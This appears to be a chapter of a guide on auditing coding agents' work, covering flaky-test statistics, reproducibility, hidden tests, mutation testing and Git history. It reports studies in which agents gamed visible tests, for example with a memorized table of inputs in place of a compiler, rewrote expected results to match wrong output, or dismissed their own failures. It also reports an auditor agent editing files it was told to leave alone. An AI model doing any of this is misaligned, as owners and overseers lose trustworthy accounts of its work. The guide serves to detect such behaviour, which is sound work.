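It is often worth trying to get a blocked check to run. Vangala and colleagues needed 15 minutes on average to debug a failed project. If adding one missing package is enough, the auditor should record both results, for example "could not be run as delivered" and "412 tests passed with the package added".

### How closely the results have to agree

When a check does run, the right standard of comparison depends on what should stay the same from one run to the next.

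Byte-identical output is the strictest standard, and the auditor can check it by comparing two hashes. It suits output that should be the same whenever the input is the same, such as a compiled program, a generated file or the parser's list of records. The standard comes from reproducible builds, a practice in which the same source code, built in a defined environment, gives the same bytes on any machine. People usually read the source code but install a compiled file, and *Lila* (2026) explains that a matching rebuild links the two. Otherwise, an auditor could approve the source while the producer ships something else. Members of the Debian Linux community launched the Reproducible Builds project in 2015 to spread the practice.

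Communities that insist on byte-identical builds can achieve them. F-Droid, a catalog of free Android apps, routinely checks for them. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) covers 15,831 successful rebuilds of package versions that had previously matched byte for byte, and 94% still matched. Container images match far less often. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) reports on repeated builds from public Dockerfiles, the recipes for such images. Few of these Dockerfiles produced the same hash twice, and most builds still differed under stricter settings. Of the differing images inspected, 43% differed in their system logs and 20% in their compiled files. An auditor should therefore fetch the exact image by its hash rather than rebuild it from the recipe.

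If two files differ for a known harmless reason, such as a date in an archive, the auditor can remove that detail from both and compare again. *No Snake Oil* (2026), a study of Python packages, calls this normalization. The record should list everything removed, because removing too much could hide a real difference. *They don't care about this* (2026) describes a looser standard, semantic reproducibility, which allows the bytes to differ as long as the two programs behave identically. This is much harder to establish, because hashes only show whether the bytes match.

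Agreement within a tolerance suits measurements and decimal arithmetic. A computer rounds after each addition, so in Python (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A program that divides a long sum among several processor cores may add the parts in a different order each time. A tolerance of one part in a billion would accept these rounding differences and still catch most real errors. To choose a tolerance, the auditor can run the base commit several times and see how much the result varies.

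A statistical test is necessary when the claim concerns an average or a rate and single runs vary by about as much as the claimed effect, because one re-run is then only weak evidence for or against the claim. Small speed-ups and small gains in model training are typical cases.

### Why an honest result may not repeat

A mismatch is not yet evidence against the producer, because many ordinary causes can change a result.

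| Cause | Example | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps and paths | The compiler writes the build date or folder name into the program | Fix both before building |
| File order | The build tool packs files in the order the disk lists them | Sort the files first |
| Random seeds | An optimizer starts from a random point | Use the recorded seed, then new ones |
| Hardware and load | A test allows a timer an error of 10 milliseconds | Use one machine with nothing else running |
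| Network calls | A test downloads a page that has since changed | Save the responses, or mark the check as not run |
| New package versions | An old package list now installs a newer release | Install the recorded versions |
| Test order | A test needs a file that an earlier test left behind | Keep the original order, then shuffle it |

Build tools can remove some of these causes. Maven, a build tool for Java, has a setting that fixes a single timestamp for the whole build. *AROMA+* (2026) considers this more dependable than changing the computer's clock. Parallel work is harder to control. *Nix* (2026) gives the example of two build steps that finish in a different order on a faster processor, which changes the output if the tool records that order.

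The expected result can change too. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-runs patches that an evaluation already judged and separates the effects of execution from changes in the reference labels. An auditor who repeats an old check needs the expected result from the original run, because otherwise a corrected test may look like a failure of the code.

### How many runs reveal an unstable test

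A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although the code has not changed. Google has reported flakiness in 16% of its tests, according to *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (Leal, Silva and Teixeira, 2026). Agents may add to the problem. The automated code analysis in *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) flagged agents' tests as potentially flaky about 45% more often than human ones, mainly because of random values and file access. Not every flagged test turns out to be flaky when run.

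Suppose a test fails with probability q on each run, independently of the other runs. It passes one run with probability 1 − q and n runs in a row with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that n runs show at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.05, ten runs give 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. To find how many runs give a chance c of seeing a failure, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, rearrange the formula:

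n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − q).

For c = 0.95 and q = 0.05, this is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 runs. With the same c, the auditor needs 299 runs for a test that fails once in 100 runs, and 2,995 for one that fails once in 1,000.

Ten clean runs are thus weak evidence of stability, since a test that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten in a row about one time in 20. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for bugs, runs each test ten times and drops any that ever fails. By the formula, it has a 60% chance of keeping a test that fails 5% of the time. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) ran each of 123 tests 200 times and found 6 unstable ones. With 200 runs, there is a 95% chance of catching a test that fails 1.5% of the time.

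Some unstable tests fail so rarely that no reasonable number of runs would reveal them. Kim and colleagues ran the tests of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times on each of 23 releases, using about 70 years of processor time. They found 62 unstable tests among 27,026, and the median one failed nine times in 10,000 runs, so revealing it would take about 3,300 runs. An auditor can usually ignore such a test because it will hardly ever affect a re-run, although a rare failure may still point to a real bug.

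The formula's weak point is its assumption that runs are independent. Repeating a test in a loop on one quiet machine mostly repeats the same conditions. Leal and colleagues describe a test that starts a timer, sleeps for a second and accepts an error of 10 milliseconds. It passed all 100 runs on a quiet machine but failed 6 of 100 when other programs were using the processor and memory. Kim and colleagues saw less instability when they followed the Qiskit developers' advice and ran fewer tests in parallel.

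More runs may not help if the conditions that cause the failure never occur. Leal and colleagues took 137 Python tests that an earlier study had found unstable and ran each 100 times on a quiet machine and up to 100 times on a loaded one. Only 62 both passed and failed, and 61 of the others passed every time. Loading the machine made little difference overall, exposing 51 unstable tests compared with 49 on the quiet machine. The sample also left out tests that depend on the order of the suite, which is the most common kind of instability in Python. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that instability is a property of the test and its environment together. For 86 unstable tests of whole applications, the test code and log were enough to identify the cause in only 42% of cases. An auditor with time for 60 runs should probably spread them over different hours, machines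 and test orders.

Developers usually re-run a build when its failure looks suspicious. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026), 68% of 52,610 re-run builds changed their outcome, and 29% of those changed only after more than one re-run. Builds that somebody chose to re-run are not typical, so the rate for all builds is presumably much lower.

Repeating a test until it passes would be a serious mistake in an audit. If the agent's change introduced a fault that shows up in half of all runs, three runs would include at least one pass 87.5% of the time. The auditor should set the number of runs in advance and count every result. The auditor should also run the base commit just as often, because a test that fails as often before the change as after it is no evidence against the agent.

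### Parameter Golf's rule for small gains

The rules of OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best very small language model in ten minutes, included a statistical test. The test applied to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in units called nats. According to the contest documentation in *record submissions*, a new record had to lower the loss by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. Evidence of some improvement was therefore not enough. The results had to be good enough that, if the true improvement were only 0.005 nats, the probability of seeing results at least as good would be below 1%.

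Suppose n runs beat the old record by m nats on average, and their standard deviation, a measure of how much single runs vary, is s. A one-sided t-test computes

t = (m − 0.005) / (s / √n)

and compares it with a threshold that falls as n grows. With invented figures of m = 0.008 and s = 0.002, five runs fall short:

| Runs | t | Threshold for p < 0.01 | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.35 | 3.75 | No (p = 0.014) |
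| 6 | 3.67 | 3.36 | Yes |
| 8 | 4.24 | 3.00 | Yes (p = 0.002) |

Six runs would be just enough, but an entrant can't know the mean and spread beforehand, so planning for eight is more sensible. The spread here is invented but realistic. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) reports noise of about 0.0014 nats at eight runs in a related contest, and uses a single run only to discard ideas that are clearly worse.

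The calculation treats the old record as an exact number. If the old record is the average of three runs with the same spread, the calculation must include its noise too. Eight new runs then give t = 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.05, so the claim fails. The related contest avoids this problem by using a fixed target. Under the rules in *modded nanogpt*, entrants have to show at p < 0.01 that their mean loss is at most 3.28.

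Parameter Golf's organizers did not keep to the published rule. In April 2026 a maintainer updated the leaderboard using a cutoff of p < 0.25 (cocohearts, 2026, *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix*). The new top entry beat the previous best by only about 0.0015 nats, too small a gain to qualify under the published rule, however many runs supported it. A participant had combined the entrant's three runs with three by someone else and calculated p = 0.127 for any improvement at all. The final version of the update gives p = 0.188, after a re-run of the previous best. An entry no better than the record passes a test at p < 0.25 one time in four, compared with one in 100 at p < 0.01.

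OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the organizers independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard and verified that each had broken the record when its author submitted it. Reproduction is good evidence for the scores, but the claim of a new record is much less certain when the gain is 0.0015 nats.

Among the same six runs, the entrant and the person who repeated the work each ran seed 42 and got slightly different scores, 1.05989 and 1.05965 bits per byte (the leaderboard's unit). A byte-for-byte comparison would have rejected this close match. An auditor should also try seeds that the producer did not choose. If single runs vary by 0.002 nats, the luckiest of 1,000 seeds will look about 0.0065 nats better than the average, which is more than the contest's whole margin. The contest's rules discourage searching for lucky seeds, and testing with fresh seeds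 removes the benefit of doing so.

The documentation waives the statistical requirement for changes that only make training faster, since these should not affect the model's results. An auditor can test that assumption by checking whether the losses before and after the change match within a tolerance.

### Executed, compiled or linted

Sometimes the auditor can run only part of a delivery, and the report should then state how far each part was checked. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that puts one of three labels on all the code it returns. "Executed" means that the code ran in a sandbox, which is the check for Python. "Compiled", the label for C++, means that a compiler accepted the code, including its data types. "Linted", the label for R, means only that a program scanned the text for known faults. The harness assigns the check by language,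 because a model that chose its own check could pick the one that takes the least work.

Without the label, a user might assume that R code nobody ran was checked as well as Python code that did run. The difference matters a lot for charts, because a linter won't catch a script that plots the wrong column. Even "executed" means only that the code finished without an error, and Fischer and colleagues point out that it can still apply the wrong formula or misread a unit.

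An audit report can put these labels next to the outcomes. If a project has a Windows installer and the auditor has only Linux, the auditor could write "tests: executed, reproduced; installer: linted, could not be run" so that the owner knows what is left to check.

### The test and speed claims of the parsing library

To check the claim that all 412 existing tests pass, the auditor of the parsing library decides beforehand to run the suite 59 times on each commit. At 40 seconds per run, this takes about 40 minutes per commit. Suppose 411 tests pass every time on both commits, but the remaining test, which reads one file from two threads at once, fails in four runs on the delivered commit and three on the base commit.

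The claim was for exactly 412 passes, so the auditor marks it as not reproduced. A narrower claim holds: 411 tests passed in all 59 runs, and the remaining test was about as unstable before the agent's change as after it. There were too few runs to rule out a slight increase in that test's failure rate. A single run of the delivered version would produce 412 passes about 93% of the time, so nothing here suggests that the agent invented its result. The auditor should note this next to the verdict, because an owner could easily read "not reproduced" as an accusation.

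To check the speed claim, the auditor runs the benchmark ten times on each commit, alternating between the two, and calculates the ratio of the median times for each pair of runs. Suppose the ten ratios average 0.866 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The claim allows a ratio of up to 0.88, so t = (0.88 − 0.866) / (0.012 / √10) = 3.69. This exceeds 2.82, the threshold for ten runs at p < 0.01, so the auditor has reproduced the claim within its permitted deviation.

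The auditor should still report the measured saving of 13.4% of the parsing time (95% confidence interval: 12.5% to 14.3%). This is equivalent to parsing 15.5% more data per second, so if "15% faster" referred to throughput, the agent's number was right and only its wording was imprecise.

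## Adding tests that the agent did not write

Re-running an agent's checks repeats only the checks the agent chose, so a worthless check that passed once will pass again. In the flush case that Gao studied, another model, Devstral, repaired the command correctly, while Qwen's repair was inadequate. Both repairs turned the project's official test from a failure into a pass, as the developers' own fix did, so re-running that test would not have distinguished them.

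Some tests pass even when the code does nothing. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks, gives an example from paperless-ngx, a document manager. In a deliberately broken version, the function that applies mail rules contains only `return 0`. GPT-5.4 tested this function on messages the program had already seen, where the correct result is also 0 and the mailbox should not change, so all three of its assertions passed. A test that used the function to mark unread messages as read would have caught the fault, because the broken version leaves them unread.

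Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it checks is missing, so an agent could pass it by deleting the file. They found 47 such checks in a catalog of agent workflows that they had already reviewed and shipped. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from the list of genuine ones, so it missed invented citations in a format that differed from those on the list.

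### Three ways for passing tests to mislead

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes three ways an agent's passing tests can mislead. The agent can treat passing the tests as its goal and stop once they pass, whether or not the software does what the user wanted. The code and the tests can share the same misreading of the request, so the tests pass even though both are wrong. Or the code can be right while the tests cover only part of it, so no test would fail if a later change broke the rest.

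*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when tests become a target for agents. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task came with a specification and visible tests of single features. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests might join tables, group rows and filter groups separately, while a hidden test would do all three in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. One agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs instead of a working compiler.

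Sion and April call the difference between the two results the evaluation gap:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Their pass rate is the share of programs that pass every test in a suite. If 20 programs all pass the visible tests and 15 pass the hidden ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. *SpecBench* instead calculates a gap for each program from the share of tests it passes. In that paper, Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers had it search for solutions. The 90th percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

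*SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, where the agent games the tests instead of doing the task. That seems too strong, because an agent that honestly tries but fails to make its features work together also produces a gap. Unfair hidden tests can produce one too. In a pilot by Sion and April with 20 short tasks, the only gap came from hidden tests that used a negative number, a case the specification did not cover. An auditor who finds a gap between the two sets of tests therefore still has to find out what caused it.

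### What an agent's own tests predict

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) compared the results of agents' own tests with those of hidden tests. Ten agents each built 73 software features in 2 to 10 stages, extending their own earlier code without feedback between stages. Their own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behavior. The rate across all stages was 50.4%, so stages where the agent's tests passed were only about two percentage points more likely than average to succeed. Even when the agent's last test run failed, 45.2% of stages passed the hidden tests.

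Errors left over from earlier stages explain much of the low pass rate, but not why the agents' own tests predict the hidden test results so poorly. When the previous stage had passed, 70.2% of all stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 71.3% of stages where the agent's own tests passed. When the previous stage had failed, the figures were 22.6% and 24.5%.

The hidden tests seem to have been fair. Wang checked 60 stages in which the agent's own tests addressed every acceptance criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. A specification stated the first failed expectation in 34 stages and implied it in 12. The existing code implied it in the other 14. The agents had often tested the right feature with the wrong expected result, or missed one of its cases.

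Agents also dismissed failures without checking them. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to something other than its own change. It had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321. An auditor who already has the base commit in a sandbox can make this check with one extra run.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examines what agents' own tests missed on tasks in finite element analysis, a method that calculates how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. The study covered all 249 completed agent submissions that failed an independent evaluation. One submission could have several weaknesses.

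| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant cases left out | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general properties checked | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took symmetry and similar properties as proof that its formulas were right |
| Code and tests shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in the same way in both |
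| Test, or its interpretation, adjusted to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna's late change produced an impossible negative strain |
| Assertions too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring |

All three of Sion and April's problems appear here, and incomplete testing is by far the most common. The 12.0% is a share of failed submissions, so it does not measure how often agents adjust tests in general. The percentages are also approximate, because language models assigned the labels. The full sets of labels from three models matched in only 104 cases, and a fourth model was used to settle the other 145.

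Hamdi and colleagues also found that models that wrote good code did not always write good tests. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code in 87.1% of single attempts, the best result of 15 models, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best result on tests, at 82.6%. An auditor who uses a model to write tests should choose one that has done well at writing tests.

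### A verifier that reads the specification first

Sion and April measured how much a second agent adds to the first agent's tests. The first agent, the builder (Claude Sonnet 5.5), received a specification with ten requirements and a few visible tests, then wrote a program and tests of its own. The second agent, the verifier, started in a fresh context without the builder's conversation or tests.

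The verifier worked in two phases. In the first, it had only the specification and the name of the code to be tested, and the researchers froze the tests it wrote. Tests written this way can't inherit a misreading from the code. In the second, the verifier could read the code but not change it, and it added tests aimed at how the program worked. It also received up to six deliberately broken versions of the program that its tests had missed, and could write tests to catch them.

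If a test failed, the builder learned which input caused it to fail, what the program had done and which requirement this violated. The builder did not see the test itself, so it could not tailor its code to the test. It could reject a complaint that contradicted the specification, and the exchange lasted at most three rounds.

The researchers ran this five times on each of three small Python services. They wrote one themselves, a service for documents and payments with 14 seeded faults. Models that were not under study wrote the other two. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote a room-booking service with 17 faults, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote an equipment-loan service with 15. Each of the 46 faults was one small edit that made a correct program fail the hidden tests while still passing the visible ones.

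| Who wrote the tests, and from what | Documents (%) | Booking (%) | Loans (%) | All faults detected (%) | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 85.1 | None |
| Verifier, specification only | 84.3 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 67,400 |
| Verifier, specification and code together | 91.4 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 76,400 |
| Verifier, specification first and then code | 92.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 95.4 | 125,900 |
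| Another provider's verifier, specification first and then code | 72.9 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 85.1 | 69,800 |

The two-phase verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did and one less often, and the two tied on the other 34. Sion and April registered this comparison before the main runs, and a difference this lopsided would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006). But the result depends on only 12 faults. None of them were in the loan service, where both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults every time.

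The difference in detection came from faults in behavior that the builder had implemented correctly but not tested. For example, the payment service has to recognize a repeated request from the same user, even if the user has logged in again since the first request. Two seeded faults tied the service's record of earlier requests to the login session instead of the user. The builder's tests missed these faults in all ten opportunities, and the two-phase verifier caught them in six.

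Most of the benefit came from the first phase, when the two-phase verifier wrote tests from the specification before seeing the code. Of its 220 detections, 186 came from tests in both phases, 27 only from the first phase and 7 only from tests written after it saw the code. In 91.1% of runs, the verifier also raised at least one question about the specification during the first phase, such as whether "case-insensitive" applies to letters outside the English alphabet. An auditor can ask the software's owner these questions before any test fails.

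The extra testing was cheap for programs of this size. At the prices Hamdi and colleagues list for the earlier Claude Sonnet 5, 126,000 tokens would cost at most $1.26.

Using another provider's model, GPT-5.5, as the verifier brought no improvement over the builder's tests. GPT-5.5 detected 13 of the faults less often than the same-model verifier did, and none more often. This is weak evidence against using different models, since the study compared only one pair and GPT-5.5 may be a worse tester. Hamdi and colleagues had better results when GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested a compiled version without seeing the source. The estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable working alone. But the models working alone could not run their code, and the study did not test a pair from a single provider, so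 the gain may have nothing to do with mixing providers. So far, the evidence for giving the verifier a fresh context is stronger than the evidence for using a different model.

The main weakness of Sion and April's study is that the builder made no mistakes. Its final program passed all the hidden tests in all 15 runs, so the analysis covered only planted faults. The results don't show how often a verifier would catch an agent's real errors or stop a faulty release. They also concern only incomplete tests, because the builder neither gamed the visible tests nor misread the specification. A weaker builder or a vaguer specification might have produced both problems. The services were small, and the researchers had revised their own service after a pilot.

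### Breaking the code to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as turning `<` into `>`, and runs the tests on the changed version, called a mutant. A failing test "kills" the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant survives, and the tests probably don't check the behavior that changed. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends the method particularly when one agent writes both the code and the tests, and names mutmut and cosmic-ray as tools that automate it.

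Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 to 10 in steps of one stops at the same point whether its condition is `i < 10` or `i != 10`. An auditor therefore has to examine surviving mutants before concluding that the tests are weak. Discarding every survivor as equivalent would be worse, because any test suite would then get a perfect score, as Bhardwaj and colleagues point out.

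Agents' tests are reasonably good at catching mutants, which are small bugs introduced on purpose, in code the agents have just written. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports on 1,962 mutants of code that agents had changed in SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, the benchmark's hidden tests caught 77.1%, and the old tests in the files that the agents edited caught only 45.6%. But just 5.2% of the mutants were caught by the agents' tests alone, so an auditor with good independent tests would lose little by ignoring the agent's.

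Writing good tests from a specification alone is harder. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), one model's tests detected 25.5% of mutants when it had a detailed specification, but only 4.0% when it had the developers' brief documentation instead. One mutant's fault appeared only with two input files. A suite written by an Opus model supplied two and caught the fault, while the Sol model's suite always supplied one. These scores can't be compared with those from other benchmarks, because the mutants differ. The drop within this benchmark still suggests that an auditor who has only a one-line request should ask for more detail before writing tests.

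A mutation score also stops being a reliable measure of the tests once somebody has used the same mutants to improve them. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, the checks rejected all 209 mutants. They then froze the checks and tried a new kind of mutation, and the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of the new mutants. An auditor should therefore generate fresh mutants instead of relying on the producer's score.

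### When the auditor's test is wrong

An auditor's test can be a false oracle, a test that rejects correct behavior because its expected result is wrong. In Sion and April's study, between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were false oracles, depending on the set-up. Most of these false oracles required something that the specification left open.

Even a low rate of wrong tests can block correct programs if a single failing test blocks a release. Suppose each of 100 tests has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.993^100, or about 50%. In the study, this rule would have blocked the two-phase verifier's program in 8 of 15 runs, although every program was correct.

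The original count was 14 of 15 because the researchers' harness wrongly called every test function without arguments, so tests designed to run on a list of inputs crashed regardless of what the program did. These crashes accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. In one run, the builder worked out that the harness had called the tests "without their arguments" and left its code unchanged. Sion and April recommend that a harness refuse tests it cannot run instead of reporting them as failures. An auditor can avoid the same mistake by keeping a separate "could not be run" category.

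A known-correct program can expose many tests that expect the wrong result, because a valid test should pass on it. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) used this method to audit solutions that five coding benchmarks had accepted. For each solution, an agent listed the requirements in the task description and wrote tests for those that the solution seemed to violate. It kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. If the audited solution then failed the test, a reviewer agent used the task description alone to check whether the tested behavior was required.

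TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 accepted solutions (34.4%), which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. It refuted 7.6% of accepted solutions on SWE-bench Verified, 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators had written its tests by hand, and 15 of 28 on SWE-Marathon. The audit used GPT-5.5 throughout, so the review could have missed a misreading by the same model. But anyone can rerun each refuting test and judge it.

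Two cases show how work can pass a benchmark without doing what the task required. In one, Navidrome, a music server, had to store the locations of album images. The agent's solution found the images but never created the database column for their locations. The official test checked only that a scan found `cover.jpg`. In the other, a function in Open Library, an online book catalog, had to report how many of a reader's notes it could not move. The agent made it report 1 whenever there was a conflict, and the official test contained exactly one conflict. TestJack's new test varied the number. Yao and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the agent meant to deceive.

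A test can pass on the reference solution and still be unfair, because any solution contains arbitrary choices. In a task on Updo, a monitoring tool, a service counts as recovered after two successful checks. The reference solution resets its success counter to 0 before reporting the recovery, whereas all seven audited solutions reported 2. The task description did not specify which value to report. TestJack classifies a description as incomplete if it never states a requirement that most models miss. By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 task descriptions were incomplete, although Yao and colleagues note that models may also skip requirements that are clear.

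Most auditors have neither a reference solution nor other models' attempts at the same task. To check behavior that should not change, they can run a new test on the base commit, where it should pass. For new behavior, they can sometimes get the expected result from another program that does the same job. If the specification doesn't define the expected behavior, auditors should report a question for the owner instead of a failure.

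Reusing tests across solutions saves money but needs care. A cheaper version of TestJack audits a few randomly chosen solutions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks it cost $4,037, 84.6% less than the full audit. This implies that the full audit cost about $9 per solution. The cheaper version refuted 72.4% of the solutions that the full audit had refuted. But only 49.2% of the cheaper version's refutations matched the full audit's, mainly because incomplete task descriptions made some verdicts debatable. A test that was fair to one solution may penalize a reasonable choice in another.

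### Auditors that change what they audit

An auditor that is itself an agent can damage the evidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues asked two commercial coding agents to review their software without changing anything. One of them edited three source files and created four editor-configuration paths. The other was reading the same files and noticed that its line counts no longer matched. Neither review was reliable until the researchers undid the edits. Because the instruction not to edit had failed, they now give each auditor a separate disposable copy. A sandbox with read-only access to the audited files also prevents this problem.

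They also treat an auditor's proposed fix as a finding and do not apply it directly. In the next round, they discarded one auditor's changes but confirmed all four of the problems it had reported. A test based on that auditor's report passed even with the fix removed, so it would not have detected the fault if it had returned.

A simple way to check the test for a fix is to remove the fix and see whether the test fails. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this for twelve earlier fixes. The tests failed as they should for eleven, but the twelfth fix had changed two places in the code, and one of them had no test.

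### What strict evidence rules cost

Evidence rules also need to be judged by how much good work they stop, because a system can avoid accepting bad work by rejecting everything. In *LoopSkill*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that lets a task advance only when its files, reports and reviews carry matching identifiers and hashes. They compared it with an ordinary coding agent, and with an agent plus an independent reviewer, on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, with 30 minutes for each run.

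The ordinary agent solved 14 of 20 tasks, the agent with a reviewer 11 of 19, and LoopSkill 7 of 19. None of the 19 LoopSkill runs completed the system's own procedure, not even the seven with correct code. Eight runs stopped over the format or identity of a report or set of changes, six over identifiers and requests during set-up, three over messages whose delivery was unclear, and two over rule violations. The agent had often copied the wrong hash or filled in a field incorrectly. The researchers conclude that software should supply every value it can calculate and that the model should make only the decisions that need judgment.

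These results are weak evidence about strict rules in general. The researchers had planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing interim results. Among the 18 tasks with a valid result for both LoopSkill and the agent with a reviewer, LoopSkill did worse on four and better on none, which could be chance (p = 0.125). The 30-minute limit also penalizes any system with extra steps. An audit after delivery partly avoids this problem because the checks don't use up the agent's working time.

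### A hidden test and a mutant for the parsing library

Suppose the delivered version of the parsing library turns `linebreak.csv` into one record, as the agent reported. Before reading the agent's parser, the auditor adds a hidden test based on the bug report and the library's documentation. As in *SpecBench*, the test combines features that each work separately, by putting a line break, a comma and quotation marks inside one quoted field. According to the documentation, two quotation marks in a row inside such a field stand for one.

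```python
def test_line_break_comma_and_quotes():
    text = 'id,note\n1,"said ""yes"",\nthen left"\n2,plain\n'
    assert parse(text) == [
        ["id", "note"],
        ["1", 'said "yes",\nthen left'],
        ["2", "plain"],
    ]
```

A parser that ends a field at the next quotation mark could handle `linebreak.csv` correctly and still fail this test. The test compares the complete records because checking only that there are three records would not reveal a damaged field.

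Before using the test, the auditor checks whether its expected result is correct. Python's built-in `csv` module returns the same three records, which supports the expected result but doesn't prove that this library must behave the same way. The test should also fail on the base commit, where the original bug splits the record. The auditor considers a second test with a Windows line break, which is two characters, inside the quoted field. The documentation doesn't specify whether the parser should keep both characters or convert them to one, so the auditor asks the owner.

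Suppose the delivered version passes the hidden test. The auditor then reads the parser and finds the line that ends a record:

```python
if char == "\n" and not in_quotes:
```

The mutant omits `and not in_quotes`, which brings the original bug back. Apart from the unstable test found during the re-run, the existing tests all pass on the mutant, as they did on the base commit. The agent's own test reads `linebreak.csv` and asserts that the parser returns at least one record. The mutant returns two, so this test also passes, and only the hidden test fails.

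The auditor can report that the fix works on the reported file and in one harder case, but that neither the existing tests nor the agent's new one would fail if a later change undid the fix. Adding the hidden test to the project would catch such a change. Future agents could then read that test, so the next audit would need a new hidden test.

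## Reading the history of file changes

The auditor checks the agent's fourth claim about the parsing library, that it weakened no test, against the project's Git history. The strength of this evidence depends on who kept which hashes.

### What a commit hash protects

Git stores each file's contents under a hash of those contents. A directory listing, called a tree, pairs each file name with the hash of that file's contents, and the tree is hashed too. Each commit's hash depends on the hashes of the top-level tree and the previous commit. Changing a test file in an old commit therefore changes the hashes of that commit's tree, the commit itself and every later commit. Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues call this a snowball effect in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025).

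Git doesn't prevent such changes. `git commit --amend` replaces the latest commit, and `git rebase` can merge, split or reorder a series of commits. The resulting history is valid and every hash matches its contents, so an auditor who receives only the new version can't tell that an older one existed. Someone who kept the hash of a replaced commit can detect the change because that commit is missing from the new history.

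Rapaport and colleagues looked for rewritten histories by comparing successive copies of 111 million public repositories in Software Heritage, an archive that keeps what it has collected even when the original changes. In 1.22 million repositories (1.1%), at least one commit from an earlier copy was missing from a later one. The true number is presumably higher, since the archive has no record of commits removed before it first copied a repository.

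Many rewrites are routine. Developers often tidy a proposed change before others merge it, and the branches holding these proposals had more rewrites than any other kind. But the researchers also found projects that had removed private keys from past commits or changed their license retroactively. They warn that an attacker could slip a malicious change into a legitimate rewrite, since the rewrite changes the hashes anyway.

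The base commit's hash has to come from somebody other than the producer, who could otherwise weaken a test in one commit, name that commit as the base, and deliver the next one with a clean diff. In the parsing example, the library's owner can supply `7c1e04a` from a copy made before the session. The command `git merge-base --is-ancestor 7c1e04a e93b5d2` then checks whether the delivered version descends from it.

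### What happened between two commits

If an agent deletes an assertion, runs the tests and puts the assertion back, the diff is empty. Git also doesn't record the commands the agent ran, their output, or the approaches it tried and dropped.

A commit history leaves out much of what an agent did. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that open-source developers had agreed to log publicly. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced was committed, mainly because people chose not to commit the rest. More than 45% of the agents' actions were shell commands, and a commit records only the file changes these make.

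A commit doesn't show who wrote a change, because its author field contains whatever name is in the settings of the machine that made it. An agent on a developer's laptop often commits under the developer's name.

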